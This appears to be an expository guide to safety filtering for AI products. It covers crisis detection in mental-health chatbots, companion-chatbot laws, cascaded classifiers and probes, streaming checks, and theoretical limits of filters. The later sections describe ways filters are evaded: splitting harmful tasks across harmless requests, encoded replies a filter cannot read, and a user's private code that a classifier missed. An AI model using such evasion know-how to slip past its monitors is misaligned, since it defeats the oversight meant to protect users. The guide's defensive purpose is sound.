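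The operator should collect harmless messages that sound alarming, such as grief, song lyrics and stories of recovery, because a test made up mostly of appointment questions will miss the false alarms that matter. About 460 such alarming but harmless messages are enough to measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within two percentage points. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 messages that show real danger, more than three times as many as MindGuard's test contains.

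## Emotional support: what happens after a message is flagged

When a filter flags a message in an emotional-support app, the app can respond in several ways, and it can combine them.

| Response | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the main model's instructions | The reply fits the danger, and the conversation continues | The model may follow the instructions badly |
| Show a crisis banner | Quick, with fixed wording and the right phone number | The user may ignore it |
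| Ask a person to review the chat | A person can judge unclear messages | Delay, cost and loss of privacy |
| Notify a parent or other contact | Someone who knows the user can step in | The contact may be the source of the danger |
| End the chat | Stops a chatbot that is making things worse | Leaves the user alone |

### Choosing a response

New instructions to the model affect its next reply, so their content matters. *Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, tested how five language models replied to 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis. All five relied on formulaic replies, often misjudged the user's situation and handled indirect signs of risk poorly. If the model is told only to mention a hotline, it may give another formulaic reply. Better instructions specify what to ask the user and what to do with the answer.

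A banner does not depend on the main model, so it still appears when the model's reply is poor. It also lets the model continue an ordinary conversation, for example about a suicide attempt many years ago.

Human review needs enough staff at all hours. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is 1,500 people a week for every million users, before counting false alarms. A review the next morning can improve the filter but may come too late for the user. Some users may also say less if they know staff can read their messages.

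Notifying a parent can help because, unlike a chatbot, a parent can stay with a child in danger. But if a 15-year-old writes that her father hits her and that she wants to die, notifying him could put her in more danger. Even in a safe home, a false alarm could frighten the family and discourage a teenager from confiding in the app again. An app therefore needs stronger evidence to notify a parent than to show a banner, and it should first check for signs of abuse at home.

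An app should offer some strong responses that don't depend on predicting imminent death, which even professionals find difficult. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. This shows that a low rating is no reason to withhold help, although the figure is not the error rate of such judgements because it leaves out everyone who survived.

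Ending the chat makes sense only if the chatbot is encouraging self-harm and the app cannot correct it. Even then, the app should first connect the user to a person or a crisis line.

### The Ash audit

Ash is a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* describes two safety systems that run side by side. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and give crisis resources in its replies. A separate safety classifier reads the user's messages without access to the model's replies or internal state, and works in stages:

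1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, picks out messages that might involve suicide or self-harm. It favours recall.
2. A slower language model checks those messages and removes false alarms.
3. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and a direct route to human support.
4. For up to five more turns, the app also monitors the chatbot's replies more closely.

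The table gives the results of the audit described earlier. Psychologists reviewed the conversations, or sessions, that a judge model had flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-injury but the safety classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
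| Caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier, risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Crisis resources from the conversational model in those missed sessions | 42 | 35 | 77 |

These numbers put an upper limit on the classifier's recall within the sessions that the judge flagged. If all 456 of its catches were real, its recall was 456 ÷ (456 + 80), or about 85%. The psychologists did not check those 456 sessions, so recall could be lower. If one in five were false alarms, it would be about 82%.

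Confirmed misses fell from 45 to 35, but this does not show that the classifier improved, because the two totals come from samples chosen in different ways. The September rule had sent the psychologists more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so in December they did not see sessions with only one or two flags.

The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions that the classifier missed, so the two systems made different mistakes. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

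All three sessions without crisis resources involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. It is fair to count that session as a failure because the app did not follow its protocol, but the conversation may have helped. A user can also receive a phone number and still be in danger. The audit did not track what happened to users after their sessions.

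Slingshot AI employs four of the six researchers and helped fund the work of a fifth. The audit included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis, because the conversations are too sensitive to publish.

### Giving the model a crisis protocol

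When Ash's classifier flags a message, a banner appears beside the conversation. The Sword Health system that Areias and colleagues tested in July 2026 changes the reply instead. After a classifier and a reasoning model have both flagged a message as unsafe, the system gives the main model a written protocol. The protocol draws on clinical tools for assessing suicide risk and making a safety plan, and includes separate guidance for threats to other people.

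To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model play patients whose profiles came partly from real mental health posts. Each conversation ran normally until the system first confirmed a risk, then split into two versions. The main model received the protocol in one version and continued without it in the other. Because both versions shared the same conversation up to the split, earlier differences could not explain the result.

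Five licensed psychologists rated the replies without being told that the study compared two versions. A proper response had to ask relevant questions, offer suitable crisis resources and match the urgency of the situation. The table gives the estimated probability of each rating, adjusted for differences between psychologists and between conversations.

| Rating | GPT-5-chat, safety layer off | GPT-5-chat, on | Qwen3.5-27B, off | Qwen3.5-27B, on |
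|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper response | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Risk ignored | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Without the safety layer, both models usually detected the danger but often responded inadequately. With the layer, the smaller open model did about as well as GPT-5-chat. The size of the improvement is uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, where the 95% interval runs from 7 to 50 percentage points. The psychologists also agreed only moderately about which responses were proper.

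The protocol did not seem to make the replies colder. Ratings of warmth and connection rose for Qwen3.5-27B and did not clearly change for GPT-5-chat, although the psychologists agreed even less on these ratings.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from the protocol. The researchers did not test a model that had the protocol in its instructions from the start, which would be simpler to build. But they cite earlier work in which more than a third of replies were still inappropriate when the model's prompt included instructions for responding to suicide risk.

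They also did not rate what happened after false alarms. The system wrongly flagged about 15% of safe conversations, so a grieving user might suddenly be asked about suicide. That may be harmless or even welcome, but an operator should have clinicians read such replies before launch. The patients were simulated, and real people in a crisis may be less clear and less cooperative.

### Distress spread across a conversation

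These responses all depend on a flag, but a person can reveal serious distress without writing any message that would trigger one. In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with three community mental health support workers from London to test how six models handle such cases.

They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with few ingredients, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the user mentioned poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawing from friends. They intended each sign to fall short of a crisis on its own, but the combination to be worrying. One version had all five signs in the last message, while the other had one in every fifth message.

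The support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. They expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or separately.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested support at all, signs spread out |
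|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 usually responded less firmly than the support workers wanted, which is largely why its figure was 3%, but it still suggested support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs. Grok 4.3 did worse on this measure and did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these conversations.

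The scores cover only the reply to the 21st message, so a model that had already urged the user to seek help got no credit for it. This could exaggerate the effect of spreading out the signs. The judge and the two best performers were all Claude models. However, one of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely with the judge, which makes a large bias unlikely.

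Peart and colleagues suggest that the differences could reflect what developers tell their models about unrequested advice. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to share information a user would want even if the user hasn't asked for it, while OpenAI puts more weight on what the user asked for. The study cannot test this explanation.

The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the filters or system prompts of a finished product, so the results show what a filter would have to add. A filter that reads one message at a time would probably add little, because a message like "sorry slow, not sleeping well" is harmless on its own. The filter would need to read the whole conversation and have a category for distress that is serious but not yet a crisis. When it flags such distress, giving the model new instructions is better than showing a suicide banner, which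 could confuse someone who has only mentioned sleep and appetite.

Peart and colleagues note that the conversations in their study are short compared with real ones, which can run to thousands of messages over several weeks. An app that checks only the current session would miss signs spread across many sessions.

### How ChatGPT's handling changed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the family alleges he died because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but that the company did not intervene. If so, the failure came after detection, and better detection alone would not have helped him.

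In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress. It also began to send some sensitive conversations to models it considered better at handling them. According to Peart and colleagues, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of GPT-5's replies that followed the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Peart and colleagues object that distress is explicit in such tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the model responds to users who reveal it gradually. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

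OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

### What the law requires

US states have led in regulating companion chatbots (those that can form a continuing relationship with a user). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists 11 states that had passed laws on these chatbots by mid-2026. The table compares the crisis rules in two of California's laws and one of New York's.

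| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis rules apply from | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2027 |
| Users covered | Everyone | Everyone | Children under 18 |
| Detection | Implied | Required, with "reasonable efforts" | Implied |
| Protocol | Required and published | Required | Required, with a published summary |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state from July 2027 | None | Independent audits |
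| Response | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, plus a further step if danger is imminent |

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The law does not separately require operators to detect such messages, but they cannot make the referral without doing so. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

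New York's law explicitly requires the protocol to include both detection and a referral, as the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) states. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the rest of the law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. A chatbot counts as a companion under the law only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A support app that lacks one of these features may fall outside the law.

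Both laws exempt bots used only for customer service, and their exemptions for technical assistance should cover most coding assistants. These laws therefore don't require a parcel firm's bot to give a suicidal customer a crisis number, although it still should.

California named its second law, SB 1119, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is less strict. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

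- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could seriously endanger the child, and tell the child about the notice;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis line.

An operator can therefore choose the crisis line and send no notice at that point. If it later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

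Adam's Law also affects what a support app can do before a crisis. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switches off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so a filter could still use earlier sessions to detect danger. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, and from treating a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device.

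In October 2026, New York passed another law, effective January 2027, that mainly restricts what companion chatbots can write to children. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features, including encouragement of self-harm. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists emotional appeals and any suggestion of a relationship with the user among the banned outputs. A reply such as "I'm worried about you" might break those rules, depending on how the state interprets them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that several categories are broad or undefined. Operators should have both a lawyer and a clinician check the wording of their crisis replies.

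Oregon and Washington also have companion-chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Washington's law requires a protocol for identifying eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Both states require operators to publish their yearly reports on their own websites, while California has operators send them to its Office of Suicide Prevention (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

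California requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number cannot show whether the filter works, because a high count could reflect many users in danger or many false alarms, and a low count could reflect few crises or many misses. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum recall. A regulator would learn more if operators also had clinicians review a random sample of conversations and reported how many people in danger received no help.

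## Running several filters in sequence

Several systems described so far run more than one filter. Credential scanners often match patterns and then use a model to check each match, and Ash's safety classifier has a quick stage and a slow one. The usual arrangement is a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes a small share to a slower, more accurate one. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the idea goes back to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones, whose early layer used little compute and rejected most of the negative examples. *Exstill* (2026) reports that leading AI companies now use cascades to screen prompts and streaming replies, and increasingly every tool call.

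### When both filters must agree, and when either may act

A firm can act only when both filters flag a message, or it can act when either does. Let r1 and r2 be the filters' recalls, and f1 and f2 their false-positive rates. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one filter makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
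|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | r1 × r2 | f1 × f2 |
| Either may act | 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2) | 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2) |

When f1 and f2 are small, the last expression is close to f1 + f2, so the false alarms roughly add up.

The next table uses two filters, each with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. "Half shared" means that half of each filter's errors are on messages the other filter also gets wrong.

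| Rule | Errors | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 90.25% | 0.25% | 78% |
| Both must agree | Half shared | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27% |
| Either may act | Independent | 99.75% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Either may act | Half shared | 97.5% | 7.5% | 12% |

If the filters must agree and they share half their errors, false alarms are ten times as common as the formula predicts. If they make exactly the same errors, the second filter changes nothing under either rule.

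Real filters do share errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier that uses word frequencies with a small language model trained for the same job. Each was wrong on about 4% of prompts, and 23% of their errors overlapped. Independent errors would overlap by 4% at most, although the paper concludes that the two filters fail on largely different inputs. An operator should therefore measure the combined error rates on labelled messages instead of multiplying the filters' individual rates.

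Filters that work in different ways tend to share fewer errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, alongside two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more harmful exchanges than combining the two classifiers.

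A cascade in which the slower filter makes the final decision blocks a message only if both filters flag it. The cascade's recall equals the faster filter's recall times the slower filter's recall on the harmful messages it receives, whether or not the filters' errors are independent. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, the slower filter, a reasoning step, blocked about 89% of the dangerous actions that the quick check sent to it.

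### Messages that never reach the better filter

A filter that takes little compute can also make some decisions alone. Majhi and colleagues built a sequence of pattern rules, a word-frequency classifier and the small language model. Each stage could block a prompt, allow it or pass it on, and the classifier passed on only prompts with scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

On familiar kinds of prompt, the full sequence had an F1 of 0.911, compared with 0.968 for the word-frequency classifier alone. The pattern rules caused the drop because they made the final decision on 18% of the prompts, which never reached the classifier. A low-compute filter that makes final decisions needs to be very accurate on the prompts it decides.

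The sequence did much worse on 3,196 harmful prompts from new sources. The first two stages let 2,307 of them (72%) through, and adding the language model caught only 397 of those. On its own, the language model caught 97.5% of the harmful prompts, so nearly all of the other 1,910 must have passed without reaching it. The word-frequency classifier had given low scores to prompts with unfamiliar vocabulary, and so allowed them.

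Sending the slower filter messages with a wider range of scores helps, but not with harmful messages that the faster filter scores near zero. An operator should also send the slower filter a small random sample of the messages the faster one allowed. If the slower filter flags many of them, the faster one needs a lower threshold or new training examples.

### What a cascade costs

Let c1 be the cost of running the cheap filter on one message, c2 the cost of the slower filter, and q the share of messages passed on:

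average cost = c1 + q × c2

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit per input and the second uses 3, the cascade averages 1 + 0.10 × 3, or 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so making it more efficient would save the most.

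The share of messages that the first filter passes on to the next depends mainly on its false alarms. If 1% of messages are harmful and the filter has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, it passes on 5.9% of messages, and 84% of those are harmless.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for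 a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply, and averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next filter, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. If the probe takes almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 × 3, or 0.165 units, about an eighth of the earlier 1.3. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction.

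| System | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false-positive rate was probably no higher than about 0.05%. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. A filter for suicidal thoughts in a support app would probably have a higher rate.

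Paid testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. These counts are too small to show that the final system is safer, but they give no sign that the savings made it less safe.

A firm that rents a model through an API usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the activations, but it can if it runs an open model itself. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter of this kind that added less than 2.4% to the response time of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

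### Reasoning only on hard cases

A single model can also save computation by reasoning only when needed. Capital One's *AdaGuard* model receives a message and a list of rules, predicts whether each rule will be hard to apply, and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. During training, the developers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. The model received the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct one wrong.

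| Mode | Average time | F1, all tests | F1, unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 2.64 s | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Reasons when it predicts a hard case | 7.45 s | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| Always reasons | 11.55 s | 89.7 | 88.2 |

Reasoning selectively took 35% less time than always reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. The case for reasoning at all is weaker, since it nearly tripled the time for a gain of one or two points. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and turned about 17% from right to wrong. The gain was larger on hard rules, so reasoning is more worthwhile for a firm with many exceptions in its policy.

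The method has the same weak point as a cascade. If the model wrongly predicts that a case is easy, it skips the reasoning that might have caught the mistake. The training and test policies also came from the same process, so the model may predict difficulty less well on a real firm's rules.

### Delay

The table compares delays measured in research papers. *Opir* (2026), which describes a family of small encoders, supplies the encoder times.

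| Filter | Delay per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Under 1 ms | Majhi and colleagues |
| Classifiers using word frequencies | 3–67 ms | Majhi and colleagues |
| Encoders, 1,024 tokens | 9–34 ms | *Opir* |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, slowest setting | 486 ms | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| DynaGuard, reading a policy without reasoning | 2.3 s | *AdaGuard* |
| DynaGuard, with reasoning | 6.7 s | *AdaGuard* |
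| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low to high reasoning | 8–63 s | *AdaGuard* |

Only large speed differences between papers are informative. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns that hardware and test settings differ too much for direct comparison. GLiGuard, for example, took 29 milliseconds to process 1,024 tokens in *Opir* but 73 milliseconds in its own developers' test. Every model was slow in the *AdaGuard* setup. Llama Guard 3 took 830 milliseconds there, though it writes only a few tokens, while Nemotron 3.5 read a custom policy in 33 milliseconds in the test described earlier.

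With more reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was less accurate, and its average F1 fell from 90.5 at the low reasoning setting to 82.0 at the high one.

Delays also grow when many requests arrive at once. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small encoder handling 194 requests a second had a median delay of 480 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 900 milliseconds. An operator should therefore test at its busiest traffic and set delay limits for the slowest requests as well as typical ones. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. Its filter met that target, taking about 60 milliseconds at up to 50 requests a second.

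The average delay of a cascade follows the same formula as its cost, but almost no users wait close to the average time. If the first filter takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 2 seconds and 5.9% of messages go through both, the average delay is 138 milliseconds. Most users wait 20 milliseconds, while about one in 17 waits about 2 seconds, usually because of a false alarm.

### Checking a reply while it streams

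An output filter that waits for the whole reply has the most context, but the user sees nothing until the end. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check one sentence at a time instead:

1. The main model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. The filter judges the reply up to that point while the main model writes the next sentence.
3. If the text passes, the user sees the checked sentence. If not, the system stops or revises the reply.

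The user waits for the first check, but later checks run while the model is still writing. Averaged over five test sets, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. That false-positive rate would be too high for most products, because about one harmless reply in 13 would stop partway through.

Yu and colleagues argue that checking every token causes frequent false alarms because the filter judges unfinished thoughts. Their results only partly support this. The token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged slightly fewer safe replies than SentGuard on two of the five test sets. But it was slower to catch unsafe replies. On one of those two sets, it caught 53% of them within two sentences, while SentGuard caught 89%. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to forecast whether the rest of a reply will be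 harmful, to help it act earlier. This raised F1 on streamed replies from 80.4 to 81.9.

Some services let the operator choose between speed and protection. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from October 2024, describes a default that holds text in a buffer until the filter has checked it. An optional mode shows text immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the harmful content. Before the warning appears, a user could read another customer's address or a description of a suicide method.

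### When a filter fails

When a filter crashes or takes too long, the product must either let the message through or hold it back. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request then completes without filtering, and the response carries an error marker. An application that doesn't look for the marker will assume the reply was checked. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instead denies an action if the server's check returns no verdict on it.

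The threshold formula still applies when a message has no score. The best estimate of the probability of harm is then the base rate, so the product should hold the message back if the base rate is above the threshold. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, holding back unchecked commands is worthwhile when letting a dangerous one through is more than 999 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That is plausible for commands that could delete a customer database.

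The estimate changes if the faster filter worked and only the slower one failed. At a base rate of 1%, a message that the faster filter flags in the earlier example has a 16% chance of being harmful, so the case for holding it back is much stronger.

### Choosing for each product

| | Coding assistant | Customer-service bot | Emotional-support app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | Command lists, then a quick yes-or-no model | Pattern rules and a small classifier | Trained classifier and a fast policy-reading model |
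| Reads what is passed on | Model that reasons about the action | Policy-reading model with the order record | Human reviewer |
| Rule for acting | Both must agree to block | Both must agree to hold a promise | Either may show a banner |
| Streaming | Show text; hold commands | Hold replies that make promises | Release checked sentences |
| If a filter fails | Deny the command | Hold promises and payments; answer simple questions | Keep talking and show crisis resources |

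A coding assistant should require its filters to agree before they block a command, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. If the filters have not checked a command, the assistant can deny it, because the agent can usually try again.

In customer service, only a few replies promise money, so the slower check can be thorough without delaying other customers. If the check fails, staff can confirm the promise while the bot keeps answering questions about opening hours.

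A support app should let either filter show a banner, because an unneeded banner does much less harm than a missed crisis. Both filters then have to read every message, so checking each one takes c1 + c2, without the savings of a cascade. Stronger steps, such as notifying a parent, still need both filters to agree and a person to make the judgement. If the filters fail, the app should show crisis resources to everyone until the filters work again. The 3.7% base rate that Farinhas and colleagues measured is well above the 1% threshold for a banner.

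## Limits that remain for every kind of filter

Adding a second filter does not help when both filters lack the information needed to decide correctly. Suppose 1,000 users send a coding assistant identical requests for an exploit, and 950 of them are testing their own systems while 50 are attackers. A filter that reads only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it makes 950 mistakes if it blocks the request and 50 if it allows it. Better training cannot bring the total below 50. In general, if a share q of the people who send a particular text mean harm, the lowest possible error rate on that text is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

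### Facts that are not in the text

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. The user could be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. A filter can look for clues in the conversation, such as a remark that the user works in a hospital, but Wybitul points out that an attacker can easily invent them. Verified-access programmes help because their evidence about the user comes from outside the chat.

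In coding, this limit matters most for security requests. It hardly affects ordinary programming, because few people who ask for help with a sorting function mean harm.

In customer service, the missing fact is usually whether the sender is authorized to make the request, and the firm often has that information on file. "Send my order to this new address" could come from the customer or from a former partner who wants the parcel. A login settles most such cases, but not when the former partner has the password.

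In an emotional-support app, proof of identity would do little to show why a user is asking a question. "How much of my medication is too much?" could come from a careful patient or from someone considering an overdose, and one person could be either on different days. The app can ask why the user wants to know. The filter also doesn't need to tell the two users apart if the same reply suits both, such as one that gives the number of a poison helpline and asks how they are feeling.

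### Harm spread over harmless requests

Users can sometimes split a harmful task into requests that are each harmless on their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a user who asks for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then combines them. Each part has ordinary uses, so a filter that blocked them all would also block a lot of normal programming. The user must already know how the parts fit together or get the model to explain it.

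A filter can catch more of these attacks by comparing conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that compares new requests with related earlier ones and sends suspicious groups to a language model. In a test with ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, a standard monitor caught 75.0% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.72% of harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. It still missed at least one campaign in eight, and a company cannot compare the requests it receives with those an attacker sends to its competitors.

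A shop faces a simpler version of this problem when someone claims many small refunds, because ordinary code can add up the refunds for each account or address. In emotional support, a user may reveal danger gradually without trying to hide anything. OpenAI calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term challenge because the signals can be subtle or buried in ordinary conversation.

### What the impossibility results prove

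A filter may be unable to reach the correct verdict even when the text contains everything needed for it. Glukhov and colleagues base one argument on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computing. It implies that if the rules allow some program behaviours and forbid others, no procedure can correctly judge every possible program. To judge certain programs, the procedure would have to determine whether a calculation ever finishes, and no general method can do that.

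Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and message length. Their other argument covers texts of limited length. If the user and the model share a code that the filter does not know, any harmless-looking reply could encode a harmful one. The filter would then have to block every reply or risk letting a harmful one through. This argument assumes that the model can reliably follow instructions for encoding its replies.

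Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only if the policy it enforces is decidable. A policy is decidable if some procedure can settle every case in a finite time. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. If the policy is undecidable, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts.

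Those errors can still be extremely rare in practice, because nearly all real traffic could be texts that the filter judges correctly. Amer and colleagues therefore stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters with limited computing time. Their main theorem concerns prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts for which no much faster filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The theorem has four main assumptions:

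- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it guards.
- The filter cannot use the model's weights or internal activity, although its developers can send the model prompts while training the filter.
- The filter has to let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working at once.

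Another of their theorems, on filtering replies, holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only if neither can work out directly how harmful a reply is. Ball and colleagues conclude that outside filters cannot make a model safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. That claim goes further than the proof, which shows that a much weaker filter fails for some model, but not how much computing a particular product's filter needs.

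### Why a weaker filter is at a disadvantage

The idea behind the proof also applies to ordinary filters. If the main model can understand a message and the filter cannot, the model may act on a message the filter couldn't judge. A coding agent can work on a problem for an hour, while its input filter may have 50 milliseconds. The same gap appeared without any attack when the main model understood the Ash user's private code for self-harm and the classifier missed it.

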